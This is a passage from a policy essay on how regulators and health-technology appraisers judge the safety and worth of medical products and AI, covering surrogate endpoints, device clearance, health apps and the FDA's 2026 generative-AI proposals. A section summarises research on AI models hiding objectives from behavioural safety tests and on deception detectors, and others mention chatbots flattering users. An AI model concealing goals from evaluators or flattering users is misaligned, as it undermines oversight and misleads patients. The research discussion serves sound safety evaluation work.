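Regulators demand much stronger evidence for drugs, but for cancer drugs they often accept a surrogate. A common one is progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. As with the heart drugs in CAST, improving the surrogate doesn't guarantee a longer life.

In February 2008, the FDA gave provisional approval to bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, for advanced breast cancer. In the main trial, adding it to chemotherapy delayed the cancer's growth by about five and a half months, though patients didn't live significantly longer. Later trials found a shorter delay and again no gain in survival, while some patients suffered serious bleeding, heart failure or a perforated bowel. The FDA withdrew its approval for breast cancer in November 2011. European regulators looked at the same trials and kept the drug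 approved for breast cancer in one combination.

In 2015, Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad, two American cancer doctors, reported on 36 cancer drug approvals that the FDA had based on surrogates between 2008 and 2012. Later studies showed that the drug extended life in five cases and found no such gain in 18. In the other 13, the effect on survival was still unknown.

Courtney Davis and colleagues found a similar problem in Europe, where regulators approved cancer drugs for 68 uses between 2009 and 2013. When the study was published in 2017, there was evidence that the drugs helped patients live longer or better in 35 of those uses, but it was still unknown whether they did in the other 33.

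Some of these drugs may extend life even though the trials didn't show it. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which is humane but makes any difference in survival harder to detect. Slowing a tumour can also spare people pain.

Patients can also die while regulators wait for survival data. The FDA approved imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia in 2001 because it cleared diseased cells from patients' blood and bone marrow. The drug turned a usually fatal cancer into one that most patients now live with for many years.

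These cases matter to anyone who wants a single regulator to weigh benefit against risk, because the FDA did that. When the only evidence of benefit is a surrogate measure, the regulator has to predict whether patients will benefit. A second body such as NICE can't predict this any better, since it usually decides soon after approval and from much the same trials. But it can refuse the full price, or pay only while the company collects the missing evidence.

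### Products that resemble untested products

A maker using the 510(k) route may not even need a surrogate, because it can rely on its device's resemblance to one already on the market. Of the 691 AI devices that Lin and colleagues studied, 668 were cleared through this route.

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used the FDA's 510(k) process to sell the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket, without a clinical trial. The process clears a device if it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL's chain of equivalence back through 95 devices and more than 50 years. The chain included metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because the implants failed too often. DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010, when British records showed that about one in eight patients had needed another operation within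 five years. Most of these patients could have had an ordinary artificial hip, which lasts much longer.

AI software will rarely do that much damage, but its predicates can be a poorer match. According to Lin and colleagues, a third of the AI devices the FDA cleared through this route trace back to products without any AI.

### Software that fails at a new hospital

A program can work well where its makers tested it and badly elsewhere. Epic, which sells electronic patient records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a program that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns staff when the risk is high. By Epic's figures, a patient with sepsis had at least a 76% chance of scoring higher than a patient without it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the program on their own hospital's patients in 2021 and found that the chance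 was 63%, compared with 50% for random scoring.

Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a finding that the program missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Nurses and doctors would have had to check many patients and would still have missed most of the sepsis cases.

Epic sold the program without FDA clearance, but clearance might not have prevented the failure. In 564 of the 691 summaries that Lin and colleagues read, the company didn't report how many sites had taken part in its tests. Among the rest, the median was four sites. Epic later released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. That should make it more accurate, but it also makes a test at one hospital less useful for predicting how well the program will work at another.

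### Diabetes apps and ordinary care

A product can also help people, but too little to justify replacing or adding to what they already have. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American non-profit that evaluates digital health products, reached this conclusion about most apps for managing type 2 diabetes.

The apps collect readings from a blood glucose meter and add reminders, advice and coaching. The FDA regulates the meters, but no agency regulates the apps, so they aren't an example of a cleared product that failed. However, they come with a meter that the FDA has reviewed, and employers and insurers have bought them widely.

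PHTI's *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024) covers eight products and 49 studies. Its main measure is HbA1c, a test of average blood sugar over about three months. People above 6.5% count as having diabetes. Apps for coaching or remote monitoring lowered HbA1c by 0.23 to 0.60 percentage points more than usual care. Doctors commonly treat 0.5 points as the smallest difference that matters, and only three of ten comparative studies reached it. Metformin, a cheap diabetes pill, lowers HbA1c by about 1.1 points.

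The comparison with usual care matters because people with diabetes often improve without an app. Suppose app users' HbA1c falls from 8.5% to 7.7%, while that of similar patients who only see their doctor falls from 8.5% to 8.0%. The company can truthfully advertise a fall of 0.8 points, but the app is responsible for only 0.3.

The coaching apps cost about $768 a year, and PHTI estimated that savings on other care would not cover this. If a quarter of eligible people signed up, an insurer with a million members would spend an extra $5.1 million in the first year. Remote monitoring would cost such an insurer an extra $21.3 million, because doctors also bill for the time they spend reviewing the readings.

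Digital health companies called the analysis flawed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Diabetes management tools not worth the cost, study finds*. PHTI's method does have weaknesses. Some of the eight products had no studies good enough to include, and PHTI assumed they performed like the others.

An average can also hide people who benefit a lot. If a third of users lowered their HbA1c by 0.9 points and the rest didn't change, the average drop would be 0.3 points, below PHTI's threshold. PHTI partly allows for this. It thinks people with high HbA1c who are just starting insulin may gain more, and it advises buyers to concentrate on patients with the highest levels and to tie payment to results. But only 29% of the studies that reported HbA1c included anyone above 9%, so companies have mostly tested their apps on people with less to gain.

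PHTI made an exception for Virta, which coaches people through a diet so low in carbohydrates that the body burns fat in their place. Some users' diabetes went into remission. PHTI was less certain of this evidence than of the evidence on the other apps, partly because people may not keep to the diet outside a study. It still recommended wider use, as long as research continued. So a value appraiser can reasonably prefer a product with a large but uncertain benefit to one with a small, well-established benefit.

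Patients in PHTI's focus groups liked having their readings, meals and medicines in one place. PHTI accepts that some people may value an app for this, regardless of its effect on their blood sugar. That is a real benefit, and people who pay for their own app are entitled to decide what it is worth. But employers and insurers have mostly bought the apps hoping for better health and lower bills.

### Pear Therapeutics

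Pear Therapeutics, a Boston company, had a randomised trial and the FDA's permission but couldn't get enough insurers to pay. Its program reSET delivers behavioural therapy to people addicted to alcohol, cocaine and some other drugs. In a 12-week trial, 40.3% of patients who used the program as part of their treatment were abstinent, compared with 17.6% of those who had only the usual treatment. The FDA authorised reSET in September 2017, making it the first app the agency had authorised to treat addiction.

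Pear went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $1.6 billion. Doctors wrote more than 45,000 prescriptions for its products in 2022, but patients filled only about half of them, and insurers paid for about two fifths of those. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and buyers paid about $6 million for its assets. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers for refusing to pay for treatments that he said worked and saved money.

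Insurers had reason to be doubtful. The trial had tested an earlier desktop version of the program, and 12 weeks is a short time in addiction treatment. In 2020 the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private American appraiser, judged that there was insufficient evidence on Pear's similar program for opioid addiction.

Defenders of certifying safety alone could say that the market worked, because insurers looked at the product and declined it. But the insurers may have turned down something that helped people, and Pear had to persuade them one by one. In Germany, a listing from one federal agency obliges all the public insurers to pay. A national appraiser could have told Pear much earlier what evidence it was missing, although it might well have turned the product down too.

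### What people think a certificate means

Many people believe that official approval means more than it does. In a study of 2,944 adults published in 2011 by the American doctors Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% wrongly believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* summarises the study.

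Schwartz and Woloshin also tested whether a short explanation would help people choose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to prevent heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol. Without the explanation, 59% chose the drug that prevented heart attacks. Among people who first read that improving a surrogate measure, such as cholesterol, doesn't always benefit patients, 71% chose it.

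In a similar test, people chose between a new heartburn drug and one that had been on the market for eight years. A note explaining that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety raised the share who chose the older drug from 34% to 53%. In both tests, adding direct advice on what to ask for made no further difference.

Avi Cherla found an effect of similar size in a newer study. People's decisions changed by 14.6 percentage points when they learned that a drug's approval rested on an unvalidated surrogate, and by 12 points when they learned that the size of its benefit was uncertain.

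In 2016, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, including Schwartz and Woloshin, reported that most of the American doctors they surveyed overestimated the evidence that the FDA requires for approval.

There is less research on AI. In a study published in 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about labels certifying that an AI system had passed an audit of its trustworthiness. The labels increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. The researchers also interviewed 12 people and found that a label could ease worries about privacy and data more than doubts about how well a system performed.

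The interviews suggest that people don't take every label as proof of quality. But the survey covered imagined systems, so it can't show what people do with real ones. The extra trust also isn't necessarily good. If a certifier has checked only how a program handles data, a label that makes patients more willing to follow the program's medical advice misleads them.

The CE mark has a similar problem. Of the 100 products that van Leeuwen and colleagues studied, 32 were in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers could certify their own products. If an outside organisation, called a notified body, has checked a product, the label also carries that body's four-digit number. This is the only difference on the label, and few patients would recognise it. Companies had also put similar products, including programs that look for blocked arteries in the brain, in different classes. Stricter rules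 have since moved most such software into classes that need an outside check.

A regulator could add one line to each certificate stating what the evidence covers, for example that the company has tested the program's accuracy but not its effect on patients. This would be cheap, and it would suit people who want the state to certify only safety, because nobody would have to judge what the product is worth. Schwartz and Woloshin's results suggest that it would help some buyers but not all. Of the people who read the note about surrogates, 29% still chose the cholesterol drug with no proven effect on heart attacks.

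## Whether the worth of a general-purpose model can be judged at all

It is easy to state what the evidence covers for a program that reads mammograms, because everyone knows what the program is for. For other products, NICE settles the population, comparator and outcomes at the scoping stage, but it can't do this for a general-purpose model that one person asks about a blood test and another asks for a poem. The intervention is also hard to define, because the developer may replace the model before the assessors have finished.

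Developers have little reason to make the specific, testable claims that the AI Now Institute found lacking. A company that claims its chatbot treats anxiety, for example, is likely to face demands for a clinical trial and scrutiny from a medical device regulator.

### What drug approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that allow drug regulators to demand tests and act on the results. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, fully meet few of these conditions.

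| Condition | Medicines | Frontier models | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule with a legal definition | A model that other companies can retrain or connect to other software | Mostly not |
| Identifiable firms | Known companies that apply for approval | A few famous developers, and a great many companies building on their models | For the developers |
| Measurable risks | Known side effects, counted in large trials | Few past incidents, and harms nobody has imagined yet | For narrow risks only |
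| Observable testing | Trials that the FDA registers and hospitals run | Private tests, which developers publish as they choose | Not yet |
| Observable development | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell, because insurers won't pay | Data-centre operators could notice the largest training runs, but not small later changes | Partly |

The lack of a fixed product is a particular problem when appraising benefit. Drug regulators can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. But if one hospital connects a model to its patient records and another doesn't, a good result at the first is a poor guide to results at the second. Without pooled data, a modest benefit is hard to detect.

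Drug regulators also know which harms to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for instance, and doctors have long known how to detect the damage and what it can lead to. AI testers mostly check for dangers people have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. They think AI's rewards are as hard to imagine as its risks, which is also a problem for anyone judging whether a system is worth deploying.

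Governments could remove some of these obstacles. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and could hire people to watch AI developers run their tests. Carpenter and Ezell don't regard any of the obstacles as permanent. When American drug law began in 1906, regulators couldn't block most medicines before sale, and they took much of a century to learn what to test for. But even a regulator with perfect access to a model would have to decide who the model was for and what to compare it with.

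### One model, two jobs

The obvious way to avoid this problem is to certify the model once and appraise each use separately. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft clinic letters, and the health service offers the same version to patients who want to know whether they need a doctor. Assume for simplicity that it makes a serious mistake in one of every 100 outputs in both uses.

In 10,000 letters, that comes to 100 serious mistakes. The doctors read every draft and catch 80, leaving 20, about as many as when they dictate letters themselves. Each letter takes two minutes less, which saves about 333 hours. If an hour of a doctor's time costs £90 and the software costs £10,000, the hospital is £20,000 better off.

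This result depends on the doctors as much as on the model. If they get used to good drafts, start skimming and catch only half the mistakes, 50 get through. The hospital then saves money but sends out 30 more bad letters than before.

Nobody checks the advice to patients, so 10,000 conversations produce 100 pieces of seriously wrong advice. Suppose nurses on a telephone line would have given seriously wrong advice 60 times, and patients deciding alone would have made seriously wrong decisions 300 times. The model makes 40 more mistakes than the nurses and 200 fewer than the patients. The total number of mistakes stays the same if five sixths of its users would otherwise have phoned a nurse and the rest would have decided alone.

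An appraiser might therefore approve the model for letters and reject it for advice, or do the reverse in a region where doctors only skim the letters and nobody answers the phone. A certificate giving the model's error rate would be accurate in each case, but it wouldn't be enough to decide whether the model was worth deploying.

Appraising a model use by use also misses much of what people do with it. Someone with chest pain will probably open the chatbot already on their phone rather than look for an appraised product. No company has proposed that use, so an appraiser has no application to consider. Medicine has a similar gap, since doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions the regulator never assessed, but in that case a doctor at least makes the choice.

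Australia's medicines regulator has tried to close the gap by holding that a general-purpose model may count as a medical device if people use it for a medical purpose. According to *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026), developers must then either stop people seeking health support through the product or show that it is safe for them to do so. Many developers might prefer the first because it is cheaper. But it would take advice away from people who would decide alone without it, the group that gained the most in the example above.

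### A board exam for software

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might evaluate products built on general-purpose models. The paper isn't even draft policy, and the FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers. Comments were due by 19 October.

For older software, the FDA's usual approach is to have companies test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. But people can type anything into a chatbot, and *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's view that the range may be too large for such testing to be practical.

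The FDA would assess the product as users would encounter it, not just the model. It would first place the product on two axes of risk. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from offering information to telling someone what to do, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong answer.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how the FDA rates example uses by risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, but advising someone whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor is rated less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one.

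The patient-advice service in the invented example would therefore rank high. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to treat products for patients as riskier than products for doctors, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. Sending too many people to hospital would count as a fault, as would sending too few. The letter-drafting program might not be a medical device, in which case a value appraiser could be the only official to examine it.

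The FDA's main idea is to test software roughly the way doctors are tested. Examiners can't show a medical student every patient the student will meet, so they test a range of abilities and then supervise the student's work. The software's exam would cover up to ten abilities, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and understanding different accents.

The company would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. It might run the software on old patient records, or in a working clinic with its answers hidden from staff. It might use actors trained to play patients, or ask clinicians to judge the software's answers in real cases. The riskiest products might need a study in which the software affects real care, but the FDA doesn't expect one every time.

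The FDA suggests setting the pass mark by comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice" (quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). This is much closer to an HTA comparator than the predicate used in 510(k) clearance is, but it could still be the wrong comparison for patients who would otherwise see nobody.

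Exams work for doctors partly because a person who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones, and has spent years on wards under supervision. We can't safely assume either of a model. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the American medical licensing exam in 2023, but hospitals did not start using it in place of doctors. The FDA's second stage should catch some of the difference between exam results and performance in practice.

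Even a perfect exam would mostly certify safety. A medical licence shows that a doctor is competent, but the hospital still has to decide whether it needs another doctor or would do better with two nurses or a scanner.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about benefit and risk before a product goes on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get such products through the FDA, has lobbied for this since 2024. It argues that a study before launch tests one fixed version and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

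The experience with drugs is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments they had made to study them after approval. Monitoring software should be easier, because the supplier can record every answer and rerun the exam each night. But the record won't show what happened to the patients afterwards, or how they would have fared without the software.

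Finally, the FDA suggests a way to avoid re-examining the same model for every product. The developer could give the agency a confidential file on the model's design, training data and known failures, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that submitting the file would be voluntary. Doing so wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and the FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose so much.

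### Arguing that a system is likely to help

Williams and colleagues propose that developers make a structured argument that their product will do good. They focus mainly on chatbots that people use for mental health support. They base the proposal on how society comes to trust therapists, who follow a professional code, train for years and have supervisors.

A developer would therefore have to set out the values the system should follow, such as putting long-term wellbeing ahead of immediate reassurance, and show that training has instilled them. It would also need a way to notice when the system drifts from those values or does slow harm, for example by making someone dependent on it over several months. Filters that check one message at a time would miss that kind of harm.

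Williams and colleagues call this "alignment plausibility", after the biological plausibility that regulators look for in other health products. The maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, for instance, explains how its light sensor tracks blood flow, which gives a regulator some reason to believe the readings.

The proposal has an advantage over a test for harmful replies alone, because the developer must also argue for benefit. The chatbots that kept soothing patients during exposure therapy would have trouble meeting that requirement. Williams and colleagues want a therapy system to withhold reassurance that would help a patient avoid their fears.

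But a plausible mechanism is weak evidence that something works. The heart drugs in the CAST trial had an excellent rationale, and they killed people. A developer's good intentions are even weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues themselves point out that leading models still flatter their users, although developers have committed to preventing it.

They want evidence from before and after release to support the argument, but would let the developer choose most of the measures, subject to minimum expectations that a regulator might set. They admit that the science of alignment is much less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility, though they think a demanding standard would push developers to improve it. That may be right, but until the science improves, a regulator would do better to use such arguments to decide which products deserve a trial than to accept them instead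 of a trial.

The argument also has to be about a particular product, with a defined health use, population and set of controls. So this approach, like the FDA's, does not involve judging the general-purpose model as a whole.

### When the version in use is no longer the one assessed

Judging a finished product works only if the product stays much the same. NICE commissioned the University of Sheffield to study this problem. Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*, define frontier AI by how much it changes and how far its effects depend on how people set it up, not by the size of the model. Their definition includes an assistant built into a hospital's electronic patient records but excludes a locked program that flags a collapsed lung on an X-ray.

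The effect of such an assistant depends on which records it can open, whether a doctor must approve its drafts, and whether it can start other tasks by itself. Its supplier can change the model, the instructions or the safeguards remotely, sometimes without changing the version number. As the system changes, good evidence about it becomes less relevant, which Hill and colleagues call "evidence decay".

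If the supplier updated its model every month, the model would change five to nine times during NICE's scoping and assessment stages, before the committee met.

Hill and colleagues want NICE to tie its guidance to a particular version, set-up and use, and to list in advance the changes that would trigger a review. Suppliers would explain how they plan to test and announce updates. They also want NICE to assess the clinician and the software together. The letter-drafting example shows that this is sensible, since the result changed when the doctors began to skim.

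They think NICE could tie guidance to versions fairly soon, after some piloting, but they class a detailed specification of each system as a longer-term aim. NICE will struggle to tie guidance to versions without that specification, because it can't tell whether a system has changed without a full description of the original.

Triggers for a review are also hard to set. Suppose the supplier of the letter-drafting program tests each new version on 500 old appointments. If serious mistakes rose from 1% to 2%, the supplier would expect to find ten instead of five, a difference that chance could easily hide. With 5,000 appointments it would expect 100 instead of 50, which is hard to miss, but someone would have to check 5,000 letters for each new version.

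Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up to advise the government, considered change as a safety issue. Its September 2026 report recommends introducing new AI tools into the health service in stages, monitoring them continuously, and giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

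*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, argues that a hospital must ask whether a model is safe and also whether these particular people are using it safely, in this place and for this purpose. An HTA body needs much the same details to judge the model's worth.

A staged introduction could therefore show whether a tool helps as well as whether it is safe, if hospitals receive it in random order.

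### Safety tests have a similar limit

In their May 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that the usual tests can't establish the gravest safety claims. Those tests examine a model's behaviour, and a model that conceals a hidden objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. If they are right, this weakens an argument that supporters of certifying safety alone might make, that officials can at least test safety even if they can't judge worth.

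Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the tests would expose half of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If all such models would conceal the objective from the tests, a clean result leaves the chance at 10%, however many tests the evaluator runs.

Researchers can sometimes do better by looking inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which a simple detector, trained on a model's internal activity, caught at least 95% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, the detector would flag at least 95 of them and 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in 11 would be right. The detector also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators don't usually have.

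Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are immature. They propose a voluntary pilot that combines three of them, and say that if it fails, governments should ask developers to prove less. One objection is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices manage well with behavioural tests and a reasoned safety argument. They reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what can go wrong.

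They do not object to behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as how often a model makes a certain error or whether it treats two groups differently. So the difficulty depends more on whether the question concerns one use or the whole model than on whether it is about safety or worth.

| | One stated use | The whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | Testers can count errors and check who catches them | Tests of behaviour can't rule out a hidden objective |
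| Is it worth having? | Researchers can compare it with existing practice | Nobody can list all the uses, users and alternatives |

Economists can value something with no single purpose by asking people how much they would want to be paid to go without it for a month, then adding up the answers. This might give a rough idea of what chatbots are worth to their users. But it leaves out everyone else the model affects, and people may put a high price on a chatbot that flatters them. It also can't show what a new model adds until people have used it for a while, and by then the decision to release it has already been made.

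### What follows for each position

Supporters of certifying safety alone can no longer argue that safety is a matter of fact and worth a matter of opinion. Of the four dangers in Amodei's proposal, loss of human control is probably the hardest to rule out by testing. Even for cyberattacks, it is much easier to show that a model can break into a network than to show that it can't. A pass would mean that the testers had found no unacceptable danger, and the certificate should be worded that way. But supporters have gained an argument about worth, because a buyer knows what it wants the model for and a central agency doesn't.

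Judging safety and worth separately remains workable if the body that judges worth appraises only finished products and keeps its appraisals up to date as new versions appear. A body like NICE could tell hospitals whether a letter-drafting program was worth its price, but it could not tell a government whether the developer should have released the underlying model, and its supporters shouldn't promise that it will.

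A single benefit-risk judgement also suits finished products, and the FDA's two axes would help a regulator decide how much evidence to demand. But when a developer wants to release a new model, the regulator would have to weigh benefit against risk when nobody can add up the benefit or say how large the risk could be. Anthropic's two-sentence determination is thin partly because the company doesn't want to go further, and partly because nobody knows how to make a more detailed judgement.

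People who want to ask first whether a system is wanted don't need to judge the worth of the whole model either. A parliament could decide that it doesn't want software to advise patients without supervision, whichever model the software uses. Approving a general-purpose model in advance would be much harder. The British minister who approved a reactor knew it would make electricity, but a minister who approved a new model would be agreeing to uses nobody had thought of yet.

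## What a second judgement costs, and who should make it

An appraiser can judge a finished product that has a stated use, but the work takes time, and people may go without the product in the meantime. Who does the work also matters, because an agency or company that wants a product to succeed may examine its dangers less carefully.

### How long people wait

In the United States, a company can legally sell a device for years before Medicare pays for it. Sexton, Perl and colleagues (2023), in *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration*, followed 281 devices and tests that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2019, mostly ones without a close predecessor. Medicare already had rules and billing codes that fitted 107 of them, and it didn't pay directly for another 110, such as surgical sealants. The other 64 needed a new coverage decision or billing code, and Sexton and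 colleagues estimate that it took 5.7 years for half of them to get one.

So the long wait affected fewer than a quarter of the devices, and it seems to have had little to do with weighing evidence. Five years after authorisation, Medicare covered about 49% of the products with the strongest kind of clinical evidence and 28% of the rest, a gap that chance could explain. Company size mattered much more. Medicare covered 68% of products from companies with at least 200 employees and 19% of those from smaller ones. This may be because a large company can pay specialists to pursue a billing code for years, in which case many patients were waiting for paperwork.

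Medicare's national coverage decisions have also slowed. AdvaMed's *Medicare Coverage Processes* (2023), from the device makers' trade body, gives an average of 309 days per request between 2003 and 2013 and 483 days between 2014 and 2022. The whole increase came from the first two phases, which went from 52 days to 228.

A second judgement can be faster than this. NICE spends five to nine months on scoping and assessment, and Germany's regulator has three months to rule on a health app. Much of the AI that reads scans doesn't have to wait for Medicare, because a hospital can buy it out of its own budget. Sexton and colleagues left out software that had no Medicare category.

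When people complain about delays to medical AI, they often mean the first judgement. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, an opinion piece by two Boston doctors, cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye disease were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. Another review found that the FDA had authorised only one of 26 AI products for digital pathology available in Europe and Britain. The doctors have ties to Harrison.ai, whose petition for an easier route the FDA had rejected, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

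These figures measure the effect of strict market approval. An HTA body can't keep a product off sale, so abolishing one would not have brought any of these devices to an American clinic. The figures also don't show that American patients are worse off, since a third of the European radiology products in the 2023 audit had no published research supporting them.

Agarwal, Assamoi and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against delay in *The Risk of Standing Still*, written for the Tony Blair Institute. They argue that governments examine the risks of adopting a technology but treat doing nothing as safe. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, so an AI program that reads X-rays there may be reading ones that nobody would otherwise read. Agarwal and colleagues want governments to compare each product with current practice on two scales, how much it improves care and how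 much risk it adds.

That is good advice, but following it requires someone to estimate the improvement. One of their examples is a program in San Diego that watches for sepsis and cut deaths in hospital by 17%, according to a study that compared patients before and after its introduction. Epic's sepsis program missed two thirds of cases at another hospital. A health service that hurried to buy sepsis software could have ended up with either program.

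### When it pays to wait

Suppose an AI tool costs a health service £400,000 a year. It has a 40% chance of producing benefits worth £1 million a year, and otherwise produces none. If the health service buys the tool and keeps it for five years whatever happens, it gains nothing on average, because the expected benefit is also £400,000 a year.

Now suppose the health service spends the first year on a trial and buys the tool only if it works. In the 40% of cases where it does, the health service gains £600,000 a year for the remaining four years:

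0.4 × £600,000 × 4 = £960,000

The cost of the trial must be subtracted from that amount, so the trial would be well worth running at £200,000 but not at £1 million.

The health service could also buy the tool at once, study it in use, and drop it after a year if it has failed. The best choice depends on how promising the tool looks at the start. The table shows the average gain over five years, before subtracting the cost of any research.

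| Chance that the tool works | Buy it and keep it | Test for a year, then buy it if it works | Buy it now, drop it after a year if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −£1,000,000 | £480,000 | £280,000 |
| 40% | £0 | £960,000 | £960,000 |
| 80% | £2,000,000 | £1,920,000 | £2,320,000 |

Testing a tool before buying it is best when the tool is unlikely to work. When it is likely to work, waiting for a test loses a year of benefit, and the health service does better to buy the tool and monitor it. If a failed tool also injures people, the case for testing first is stronger, however likely the tool is to work.

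Delays quickly reduce the value of both ways of testing. If the first trial took four years instead of one, only one year of benefit would be left, and the average gain, at a 40% chance that the tool works, would fall from £960,000 to £240,000. If the health service bought the tool at once but took three years to drop a failure, the gain would halve to £480,000. If it never dropped failures, the gain would be zero, the same as if nobody had studied the tool.

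### Approval on condition that the evidence arrives

Germany has tried paying for health apps on a large scale before their benefit is proved. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe apps at public insurers' expense. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps to list, and it can provisionally list a low-risk app before the maker has proved any benefit. The maker then has 12 months, or at most 24, to produce the evidence.

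BfArM had listed 74 apps by the end of 2025, according to the insurers' national association (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026). Only 14 had proof of benefit when they were listed. BfArM listed the other 60 provisionally. It has since made 34 of those permanent and removed 16, and the other ten are still in their trial period. So about a third of the apps that finished the trial period failed it. All the apps needed a CE mark to be listed, so doctors couldn't have used the mark to tell which ones would fail.

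The permanently listed apps have better evidence behind them than most medical software. Each has had a randomised trial, according to the *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) by Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, an association of app makers.

Price is the scheme's main weakness. A maker can charge what it likes for the first year. The average first-year price in 2025 was €544, while the prices that insurers later negotiated averaged €227. Insurers can reclaim the difference only from the thirteenth month onwards. They can't recover the nearly €8 million they paid in first-year fees for apps that BfArM later removed. Paying more than the negotiated price in the first year cost them €56 million in all. Some apps have price ceilings, but those that depend mainly on AI are exempt.

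Removing an app can also be difficult. BfArM delisted sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraines, after 24 months because it saw no proof of benefit. The maker went to court and a judge ordered the app back onto the list, so insurers kept paying €690 per prescription. The company entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, owing insurers perhaps €10 million or more, most of which they don't expect to recover. BfArM removed the app again in January 2026, after a higher court's decision.

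The insurers want to abolish provisional listing. BVMed, which represents device makers, calls their report one-sided and suggests that unclear or very high demands for evidence may explain some of the failures. Both sides have money at stake. Of the 50 apps that have finished the trial period, 34 passed, and at that rate buying first is the better choice in the invented example, as long as the price is reasonable. Insurers also propose applying negotiated prices from the first day, which would avoid most of the waste without making patients wait for apps that work.

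Medicare has a similar scheme, coverage with evidence development, which it used for aducanumab. It pays for a product only when the patient takes part in an approved study. *Real-world evidence for coverage determination of treatments for rare diseases* cites a review of 26 such programmes between 2005 and 2021, which lasted between one and 16 years. Medicare lifted the study requirement in three of them and revoked national coverage in two, those for artificial hearts and home oxygen for cluster headaches. Even these two products did not necessarily lose their funding, because Medicare then left regional contractors to decide whether to pay, according to Alliance for Aging Research's *Facade of Evidence* (2023).

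By July 2023, researchers had completed only 32 of the 116 studies that Medicare had approved, and 53 of the 116 had led to at least one publication, according to *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program*. The scheme also has no deadline for a decision. Medicare revises its coverage only if its own staff start the process or somebody asks, as Zeitler and colleagues (2022) explain in *Coverage With Evidence Development*. In 2023 its advisers voted for milestones to stop studies from continuing indefinitely, BioWorld reported in *US MedCAC panel votes in affirmative for milestones for Medicare CED studies*. Germany sets deadlines, and although they slip, they have led to 50 decisions in about five years.

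NICE calls its version early value assessment, and used it for the software that looks for lung cancer and broken bones on X-rays. It is a quick review of products that could meet an important need but don't yet have enough evidence for a full appraisal. The committee considers what evidence is missing, and whether the NHS can safely use the product while the company collects that evidence. The makers of the fracture software are still collecting theirs, so NICE hasn't yet had to decide what to do if a product performs worse than hoped.

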